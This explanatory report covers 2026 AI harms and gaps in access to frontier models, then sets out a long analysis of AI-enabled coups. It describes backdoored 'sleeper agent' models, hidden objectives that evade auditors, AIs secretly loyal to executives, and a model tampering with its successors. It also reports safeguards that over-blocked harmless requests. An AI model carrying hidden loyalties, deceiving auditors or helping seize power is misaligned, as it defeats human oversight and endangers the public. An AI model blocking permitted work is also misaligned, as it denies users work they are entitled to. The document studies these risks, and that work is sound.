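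Companies in the same experiment differed widely, however. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, so an applicant could do better by trying elsewhere. If most companies bought the same screening model, it might disadvantage the same people at all of them. Some screening companies are already large enough for this to matter. In a lawsuit against the hiring software company Workday, a US court noted in 2025 that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the period in question. The plaintiffs claim that the software discriminates against older applicants, which Workday denies.

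### How severe could these harms become?

In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, experts rated toxic content and discrimination separately and explained their ratings in writing. The published comments are a selection, so they are a better guide to the arguments than to how many experts held each view.

One expert thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, because that would also require something like a widespread collapse of institutions. But the same expert thought coordinated campaigns during elections or wars could cause severe damage in countries with weak institutions. Another expert objected to treating users as innocent victims, and wrote that most toxic content comes from people who prod the model into producing it.

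The antisemitic posts fit the first expert's view, since they were vile but xAI could stop them within a day. The argument about users is a less convincing reason to rate the harm low. Users asked Grok for the sexualized images, but it was the people in the photographs who suffered. A third expert wrote that exposure to toxic and unsafe content had already led to deaths. The suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI would be examples, if the courts accept the families' account.

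Experts who worried about discrimination pointed to systems that are already making decisions. One put a 70% probability on substantial harm and 30% on severe harm, because organizations are rapidly adopting AI in hiring, credit, healthcare and criminal justice without adequate safeguards. That gives an expected severity of 3.3, not far below the panel's average of 3.44 for false information, even though this expert assigned no probability to catastrophe. Another expected unintentional bias to cost more than $2 billion a year, but doubted that practical measures could keep the cost below $20 billion. This expert didn't explain where either number came from.

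An expert on unequal performance gave a more concrete example from medicine. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups, so patients who need a transplant may not get one in time. For years, American laboratories used a formula that raised the estimate for Black patients. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that after hospitals dropped it, more than 14,300 Black patients received credit for time they should already have spent on the waiting list, an average of two years each. The formula was a simple equation rather than AI, but it shows that a biased score can endanger thousands of people without using offensive language. The expert also asked what the alternative would have been. If it was an expensive blood test that many of the same patients couldn't get, the formula added less harm than it first appears.

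The experts also disagreed about who should prevent such harm. One compared developers to knife makers, who shouldn't have to sell blunt knives just because some customers commit crimes. But unlike a knife's sharpness, a screening model's bias may not be obvious to the employer using it. Another thought cloud companies share the responsibility, since many smaller developers simply switch on the bias detection these companies provide and trust it to work.

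The most serious claim in the comments is that governments use biased systems on purpose, and the expert who made it cited the treatment of Uyghurs and Palestinians. There is good evidence for deliberate profiling of Uyghurs. Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times in 2019 that the authorities in one Chinese city had used facial recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. Democracies have also done serious harm with biased systems, though usually without intending the bias. The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. It is unclear how many of the accusations began with the model, because harsh laws and officials' own prejudices also contributed.

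Better tests for bias might have helped the Dutch parents but would do little for Uyghurs, because the Chinese authorities wanted software that could single them out. Neither government needed a frontier model, so the experts' argument about states supports a high rating for discrimination but is little evidence of how dangerous exclusive access to the most capable systems is.

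## How far apart are the strongest private models and those the public can use?

In 2026 the leading developers kept capabilities from the public by releasing some models late, releasing others with certain abilities blocked, and keeping at least one for their own use. A delay is the easiest to measure, because it ends on a known day. A developer can keep an ability blocked for as long as it likes, and outsiders can usually judge an unreleased model only by the results its developer publishes.

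### Mythos Preview and its public successor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, without releasing it to the public. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that day that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic expected other AI developers to reach the same capabilities soon.

Anthropic chose the first users, mainly organizations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI were both working with government agencies to decide who would get their cyber models, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for input and $125 for output. It set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover the chosen users' costs, so money was not the main barrier for them.

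Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations to join the original 50 or so. At least one uninvited group gained access through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Fable 5 was more capable than anything it had released before. The public could now use a model of this class for most kinds of work, but not for hacking or sensitive biology, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked such requests. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of vetted partners the same day.

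Anthropic's lead over its main rival was shorter. On May 7, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. OpenAI offered the public a version with strong safeguards and gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had fewer. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos, though Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test. Anthropic had therefore lost its monopoly within a month, but OpenAI restricted access in a similar way, so the public still couldn't use the blocked abilities.

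### The US government as gatekeeper

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of frontier models. It encourages but doesn't require developers to give the government early access, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Trump's executive order has the government run classified tests to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models" (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Agencies had until August 1 to design the scheme. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period covers only the government's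 head start over the partners. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check why a model qualified.

The government also used a compulsory power that summer, an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This time people lost a model they were already using. Fable 5 later returned to general use, according to the notices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos 5's return was narrower. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces that the export controls "have been lifted", but says access was restored for a set of US organizations that the government had approved. The notice mentions no foreign partners, even though Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to more than fifteen countries. Both models were back before Anthropic released their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

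OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public late for a related reason. OpenAI first offered it as a limited preview at the government's request, then released it publicly on July 9. By midsummer, the government had influenced who could use the newest models from two leading companies, in one case through a directive and in the other through a request.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own risk framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1 it had decided that Astra was at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack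 on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3, but limited the fullest cyber capabilities to "alpha testers", whom Fortune (2026) describes as a handful of partners. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how it picked them. Defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue were to get access later.

Ordinary users got a model trained to refuse more. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. Accounts that OpenAI judged risky had a wider range of requests refused. The help someone could get from Astra therefore depended on whether they were a suspect customer, an ordinary one, an approved defender or an alpha tester. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work too, including work with no obvious connection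 to security.

The company itself had the model for at least 27 days before the rollout, counting from August 7. This head start may have helped it less than usual, because it delayed parts of Astra's development during those weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Google's cyber models

Google had begun restricting access earlier in the summer with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a smaller, specialized model it announced on July 21 for governments and trusted partners only. It did not publish its selection criteria or a date for general release (TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026)).

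Google explained itself better in September, when it launched the Fairwind Program around a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) lists the groups given priority: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and makers of widely used software. The program already had more than 650 partners.

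Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access to the model. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may let only their own security teams use the model, must track how those teams use it, and may not share or resell access. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so it is easiest for existing Google customers to apply.

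Google announced its new flagship model, Argon, on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google first gave access to cyber defenders and testers it trusted, and also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Kavukcuoglu announced the wider release on October 13, a delay of 13 days.

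The wider release of Argon covered developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but not users of the free Gemini app (Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). The cheapest subscription that included it cost $20 a month in the US. Google planned to give the version without cyber guardrails only to trusted defenders and its own staff.

### The position in November 2026

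On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra specially trained for security work. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's program for authorized attack testing, could use it, though OpenAI planned to open it to the rest of the program.

The training affects the size of the gap. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most security tasks, even those Astra did not refuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). An ordinary user who got around all of Astra's safeguards would therefore still have the weaker model.

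Four days later, by contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented a public and a restricted version of the same underlying model on the same day, at the same price. Officially, the public did not have to wait this time, but Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners had already been using Fable 5.2 in a preview for a while.

Fable 5.2 still doesn't do penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), write exploits or help with most biology research, and older Opus models handle those requests (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). But in early testing, Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. If the safeguards are as robust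 as before, many of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless requests.

Getting into the restricted group had also become easier. In April, Anthropic had picked its partners, but by November security teams and life scientists could apply through standing verification programs. Business customers outside those programs could use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through a product that scans code for flaws. OpenAI said thousands of security professionals took part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The restricted versions still had far fewer users than the public ones, but they were no longer confined to a few dozen organizations.

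### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's staff use a new model before anyone else, and some models are never used outside the company. On October 6, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

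Mathematicians could read the manuscripts, but they couldn't give the model their own problems. The manuscripts also cover only the model's successes, so readers can't tell how many problems it failed to solve. Nobody can say how many months ahead of public models it is until OpenAI releases it or the public gets a comparable one.

Internal use can also help a company build its next model. Google said that Argon had raised the number of code changes its AI agents submitted internally by more than 35%, while nearly a third fewer changes had to be undone, Digital Trends reports. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, found that internal models roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's AI progress, though with many uncertainties, according to Denar.mk. At that rate, a company with exclusive use of its model would extend its lead unless its rivals' own models helped them as much.

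### What the tests show

Most published scores differ little between the public and restricted versions of the same model. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For coding, office work and computer use, it reports only Fable's scores.

Cybersecurity is different, but the published figures don't compare the versions directly. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to rediscover 1,829 software flaws that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%, a difference of about 152 flaws. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.2 on this test, and ordinary customers cannot switch off Opus 5.5's safeguards, so the gap the public faces is probably wider.

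The same results suggest that the restricted models' lead in underlying ability can be brief. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1, a recent restricted model, by 3 to 6 percentage points on all three of the cybersecurity and biology tests for which Anthropic gives scores. Anthropic was already selling Opus 5.5 to the public, as the model it recommends for most everyday work, so only the safeguards kept users from these stronger abilities.

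Comparing models from different companies is harder. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on another security test, but the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

Work on real software gives a better idea of what exclusive access adds. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker, Mozilla, had already hardened using several earlier frontier models. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by all the other frontier models it tried, so at least one other model had caught each of the rest. Both results come from companies promoting their own products. If they hold up, most of the flaws a restricted model finds can also be found with its competitors, and only its users know about the remaining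 minority.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone the companies turn away can still use the best open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

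If open-weight models also lagged by four months in hacking, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview in about August 2026. That may be too soon, because the lag in a specialized skill may differ from the lag in general ability. Flynn, a vice president at Google, writes that smaller open-weight models might struggle to repair complicated flaws, though Google sells an alternative to them. The Vanguard USA relays that some security researchers told TechCrunch that attackers with modified open-weight models already have an advantage over defenders restricted by Daybreak Blue's limits. This suggests that open-weight models are useful for attacks, but it doesn't show that they match Mythos Preview.

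The lag also depends on which frontier model the comparison uses. If a developer's private model is two months ahead of the best public model, and the best open-weight model is four months behind that public model, the private model is six months ahead of anything people can download and run without the developer's permission.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

One way to turn months into capability is to look at how long a task a model can complete. METR measures this by the time a skilled person would need for the same task, and looks for the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that this length doubles every four months, which is roughly the pace that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026. A model that is *L* months ahead can then do tasks that are longer by a factor of

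2^(*L*/4).

A lead of two months gives a factor of 1.4, six months gives 2.8, and twelve months gives 8. If the best public model could handle tasks that take a person ten hours, a private model two months ahead could handle tasks of about 14 hours, and one that was a year ahead could handle tasks of 80 hours. Applied to the gaps of 2026, the formula gives these results:

| Gap | Length | Factor |
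|---|---|---|
| Argon, from announcement to paid release | 13 days | 1.1 |
| Astra, from OpenAI's first warning to rollout | 27 days | 1.2 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 63 days | 1.4 |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier | about 4 months | 2 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, for hacking tasks still blocked | 216 days | 3.4 |

These factors are only a rough guide, partly because they depend heavily on the doubling time. A six-month lead means a factor of 4 if task length doubles every three months, but only 1.8 if it doubles every seven. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear right answers, so progress on them may be weak evidence of progress in biology or military planning. And a model that succeeds half the time on 14-hour tasks isn't 1.4 times as useful, or as dangerous, as one that does so on 10-hour tasks.

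The formula suits delayed releases better than blocked abilities. Someone who waits 13 days for Argon gets the whole model except what Google has blocked, but waiting doesn't help someone get an exploit from Fable 5.2, which is as good as Mythos at most other things. The factor of 3.4 in the table is how much the frontier would have advanced, at the assumed pace, while the public went without that one ability. It doesn't describe Fable 5.2 as a whole.

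A small lead can matter more than its size suggests in a race to find a software flaw, but a lead of a few weeks may make no noticeable difference in other work, such as drafting contracts.

### What the public can use

By most measures, access to AI became more equal in 2026. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users, up from the 800 million OpenAI reported in October 2025. Most of what the leading models can do is available to anyone with a subscription.

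Prices also fell, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview in April to $8 for Mythos 5.2 in November, a drop of 68%. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $50 on Mythos Preview. It would cost $16 on Fable 5.2, and $4 on Argon at an introductory price that was due to double after November 30. At that introductory price, Argon matched Astra on a broad index of AI tests at 60% of the cost per task, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

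The most valuable work can take so many tokens that it is expensive even at low prices per token. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential flaws, or about $1,270 each. A government or a large company could easily pay that, but most volunteers who maintain free software could not, even if OpenAI gave them full access to the model.

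## How could exclusive access lead to a catastrophe?

The leads of 2026 lasted weeks or months, and the capabilities the public lacked were mostly help with hacking and biology. For exclusive access to lead to a catastrophe, someone would need a much larger lead, or a way to turn a short one into power that outlasts it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how that could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of very advanced AI. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country.

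The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can do physical work through robots. No such system existed when the three published the argument in April 2025, but they noted that many researchers and company leaders thought one could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Why a coup has needed many people

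Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had taken power eventually handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed.

The army's cooperation matters most in a coup. In his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they back whoever they expect to win. A small faction can therefore succeed if the rest of the army believes it has already won. Forethought explains that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there expect one another to defend the constitution, so hardly any will join a plot.

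An elected leader can also dismantle a democracy from within by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Political scientists call this an executive coup, and Davidson's main example is Venezuela. It takes longer, and the leader still needs helpers, who usually want a justification they can believe in.

AI could remove this dependence on helpers. If robots can fight and AI systems can run ministries and factories, whoever controls those systems needs to persuade far fewer people. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies of an advanced system, each working around the clock. The estimate assumes that the AI uses computation as efficiently as a human brain does. Replacing soldiers and factory workers would also require large advances in robotics. If all this happened, strikes would be much less effective because machines could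 do the strikers' jobs.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Cheap AI labor alone would not put one group in charge, because that group's opponents could use AI too. Forethought identifies three circumstances that would favor a group plotting to seize power.

One way is through an AI workforce that openly obeys its leader. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers formally do. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but with robots, someone has to decide in advance when they should refuse. The law is least clear in the situations that matter most, such as a dispute between a president and a court over who has the final say. If war seems close, a government may deploy the robots before anyone has decided which orders they should refuse.

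A catastrophe could also come from AI with a hidden loyalty. It would appear to serve the army or a ministry while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to each new generation without any employee noticing.

Researchers have built crude versions of this. In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. The following year, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The team that could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can, failed. The other three, which could also examine its parameters and training data, succeeded. That is a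 single failure, but it fits Forethought's concern that auditors with limited access would miss a hidden loyalty. But Forethought also judged in 2025 that secretly building one into a prominent model would still take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice.

Exclusive access is the extreme form of access concentration. If everyone had equally good AI, people plotting a coup would face opponents with equally good strategic advice and computer defenses. With exclusive access, the plotters could out-plan the courts and parties trying to stop them, break into systems that others couldn't defend, or develop weapons without employees who might report them.

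Forethought expects access to frontier AI to narrow to fewer developers, and to fewer people within each one. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027. A government could also merge the leading projects into one for security reasons, as a US congressional commission has proposed. The first developer to automate AI research might also widen its lead over the rest.

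Many employees at AI companies can currently use the newest models, often with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, companies may restrict access for staff as well as the public. Forethought doubts that these restrictions would bind a chief executive, who could demand full access by citing productivity, or a head of state, who could cite national security. Automation would further reduce the number of people with access, since researchers replaced by AI would no longer need it. A handful of people might eventually direct a huge AI workforce whose abilities nobody else knows about.

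Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether a president could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. The president would most obviously use a superior AI adviser to work out how to put loyal AI systems into the army and the government. Without those systems in place, the AI would have to invent weapons so good that a small stock of them could defeat an existing army, and Davidson admits that this relies on the more science-fiction-like claims about superintelligence.

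A president who commands an army of obedient robots could stage a coup without exclusive access to the best AI models. The public could have the same chatbots as he does and be no safer, so wider access would not remove this part of the coup risk.

Company leaders and heads of state also start with different advantages. A company already has its own models but no army, so its leaders would need a hidden loyalty that stays undetected through years of outside testing. Davidson points out that someone might discover a new test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. A head of state can openly demand loyal machines and claim legal backing, but has to get the technology from someone else.

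### A research lead that widens itself

A developer with a better unreleased model can use it to build the next one, as METR's estimate suggests Anthropic was doing by late 2026. A simple model shows when this would widen the developer's lead. Suppose it is *L* months ahead. Its better tools let it gain another *kL* months on its rivals each month, while the rivals recover *cL* months by hiring its staff, copying its methods and training on its models' outputs. The lead then changes each month by

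(*k* − *c*) · *L*.

With *k* at 0.10 and *c* at 0.05, a two-month lead grows to about 3.6 months in a year. If the values are swapped, it shrinks to about 1.1 months. Both values are invented, and nobody has measured *k* or *c* well. But under the formula, automated research produces a runaway lead only if it helps the leader faster than rivals can copy the results. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month, which suggests that rivals could still keep up in spring 2026.

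Acceleration can also widen the gap between a company and the public even if no company gets ahead of another. Forethought makes this point about release delays. Suppose, as before, that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months at the present pace. If progress speeds up by a factor *s*, a delay of *d* months puts the public behind by a factor of

2^(*s* · *d*/4).

A two-month delay gives a factor of 1.4 at the present pace, 2 at twice that pace and 32 at ten times that pace. A two-month safety review that leaves users only slightly behind in 2026 could therefore leave them far behind in a period of very fast progress.

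One of the main disagreements is whether progress could ever become that fast. In 80,000 Hours' interview with Hadshar, the host asked whether the argument requires extreme assumptions about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The most dramatic scenarios do, because a company would have to fit decades of ordinary research into a short time to secretly outclass a national army. The scenario of a president with a loyal robot army requires less extreme assumptions, because rival companies could have equally good AI but be unable to install it in the president's robots.

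### Advantages that outlast the lead

Early access can matter even after everyone else catches up, if the early user has gained a lasting advantage from it. A company that automates its own work first could earn more and spend the money on chips and data centers, leaving its rivals unable to get them. Forethought adds that a leader might lobby for restrictions on competitors or even sabotage them. It also compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because building a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little.

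Governments could also become less accountable. This often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue, because their rulers rely less on taxes from citizens. Forethought suggests that it might also happen to a government funded mainly by a few giant AI companies. It could happen without a plot or a secret model, and ordinary people could have excellent AI and still lose the bargaining power they had when their government needed them.

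In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that growing inequality and the gradual erosion of people's ability to understand what is going on could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. They would also be harder to recognize, because no single event would show that a line had been crossed.

A state with much better AI might disable an opponent's defenses or develop weapons that the opponent cannot match. But a short lead may not be enough to secure lasting control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that monopoly to establish permanent control over the Soviet Union. An AI lead might be more useful because the same technology could speed up research, spying and weapons production, but a government would still have to be willing to use that lead.

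Davidson thinks the leading country's willingness to dominate others depends on who holds power inside it. In a democratic United States, he told AXRP, many groups would oppose domination of allies such as Britain, and competing companies would push down the price of AI for foreign customers. A dictator could order all the companies to charge as much as possible. A coup in the leading country might therefore harm people in other countries.

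### Control over what public models say

An owner also has power over a model that everyone can use, because the owner decides how it answers. The risks of concentrated access and harmful outputs overlap here, because a few companies and the governments that regulate them can slant every answer at once, misleading far more people than a single slanted answer would.

The clearest evidence comes from China, where rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compares Chinese and foreign models' responses to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their answers tended to be shorter and less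 accurate. They were also more restrictive than the foreign ones in English, so censored Chinese training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. The center is part of a rival government, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

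A state can influence models that it neither owns nor regulates. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight and colleagues trained a model further on text from Chinese state-coordinated media and found that its answers about China's political institutions became more favorable. Commercial models also spoke more favorably of governments with little press freedom when asked in the country's language. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language therefore shapes what foreign companies' models learn from text in that language.

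Democratic governments have milder ways to apply pressure. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers government purchases, but it could also affect the models other customers use, because a developer may not want to maintain a separate version for the government.

Private owners can act faster than governments. Davidson told AXRP that Elon Musk was "totally shameless" about changing Grok's instructions to promote his own politics. In 2025, The New York Times put a set of political questions to successive versions of the chatbot and found that updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. Musk publicly complained when Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation. The next day, the answer was low birth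 rates, one of his favorite subjects.

This kind of slant can influence people who never ask for political advice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. One session on one topic may have a modest effect, but an owner could repeat it across many topics for as long as people use the assistant.

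Competition limits this power, as long as people can switch to a model with a different owner. Open weights limit it too. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Outsiders can also discover a slant in a public model by asking it questions, as all these researchers did, but they can't do that with a model that the company uses only internally.

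### What outsiders can see of internal models

When a developer releases a model, customers complain about its faults, academics test it, journalists publish its worst answers, and the company often responds. Internal use gets none of this scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a developer may configure the model differently for its own staff, give it privileged access to company systems, and use it for higher-stakes work than customers do. People who test the public version may therefore learn little about what the internal one can do.

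Most legal obligations on AI developers begin when they release a system to others, which is too late to address the risks of exclusive access. Developers have to disclose little about models they keep for their own use, yet the choices a company makes about those models today help determine what it will release later.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them. A company that keeps a model to itself can automate the work of its AI researchers, who are its scarcest and most valuable employees, while hiding its progress from competitors and regulators. Apollo feared that a model with goals of its own might tamper with the development of its successors, or that the people in charge might gather enormous power before anyone outside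 knew.

Later events support the first half of Apollo's warning more than the second. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model shows that a company can hold back an advanced system for a time. But developers need revenue from customers to pay for their data centers, and in 2026 the main companies kept releasing strong models within weeks or months of announcing them. Developers would have more reason to keep a model entirely private if they could make more money by using it than by selling access to it.

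Developers' internal use of AI gets some outside scrutiny. METR estimated the effect of Anthropic's internal models, and since January 2026 a California law has required large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials could learn about a dangerous model from these summaries, but they would be less likely to learn that an executive was misusing one, because the company writes the summaries.

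### Would rivals, employees and soldiers prevent a coup?

The most direct objection is that no developer stays far ahead for long. Forethought replies that past leads are a poor guide to a period when AI automates AI research or a government merges the leading developers. It also argues that having several companies with similar models would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a head of state could still make the army's machines loyal to himself. Davidson still sees a large benefit in having even two independent developers. Each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could have one company's AI control a robot and give the other company's AI the ability to shut it down.

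Employees also make a secret coup harder to carry out. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that researchers often move between AI companies, which spreads knowledge and makes large secrets hard to keep. Davidson agreed that a company that told its staff about a planned coup would fail, but he argued that the danger comes later, once AI does the work that now requires those employees. The number of people who still understand and control a company's AI development is therefore a useful warning sign, which outsiders could in principle monitor.

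Armies and courts still consist of people, but Forethought argues that a coup would not require full automation, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene. Davidson suggests that control of 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This condition would be hard to meet, because the 90% would include human soldiers who have sworn to defend the constitution, and according to Singh's theory, they would resist if they expected one another to.

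Davidson also concedes that simple descriptions of a robot army omit most of the difficulty. A modern force would contain hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment, and its security staff already look for foreign tampering. It might be impossible for one company to secretly control all of those systems.

Filan raised a problem with secretly loyal AI. A model that can deceive everyone else about its loyalties might also be deceiving its owner, so a would-be dictator could end up handing power to the AI. Davidson doubted that this would deter a company that trusted its own safety tests, since its tests would be better than those of outsiders. But he accepted that executives who genuinely feared losing control would be slower to push for the army to use their systems.

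There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but military coups in mature democracies have been extremely rare. Companies have occasionally helped to overthrow governments, as American fruit companies did in Central America, though Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over its home country. He considers this record a weak guide because past plotters needed human support, and AI might change that. That is reasonable, but it also means the argument that AI could enable a takeover can't be tested against history until the necessary AI exists.

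His own estimate shows how little there is to go on. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up". He reasoned that someone would have to attempt something outrageous and that the attempt would have to work, and supposed that such steps might have a probability of 40% each. That gives

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 16%. At 30% each the result would be 9%, and at 10% each it would be 1%. No data favor one of these inputs over the others. Davidson also remarked that his figure might be too low, because presidents and company leaders offer two separate routes.

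Agreement among the people who study this risk is weaker evidence than it might seem. According to *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, the work comes largely from Forethought and two smaller groups. Hadshar wrote two of the best-known texts on the subject, this one and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing a career.

### Which premises hold in late 2026

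Forethought wrote in 2025 that all three of its risk factors depended on AI far more advanced than what existed then. Some of the premises have since come closer to being true, while others have hardly changed.

| Premise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A few organizations control the strongest models | True |
| They withhold some dangerous abilities from the public | True, mainly for hacking and biology |
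| AI speeds up the development of better AI | Partly true, by an uncertain amount |
| AI matches or beats experts at skills useful for seizing power | Partly true for hacking and persuasion, untested for political strategy |
| One developer is far ahead of all others | False |
| A few leaders have access that their own researchers lack | No public evidence |
| A developer can hide a loyalty from expert auditors | Unproven |
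| AI can replace most soldiers, officials and workers | False |

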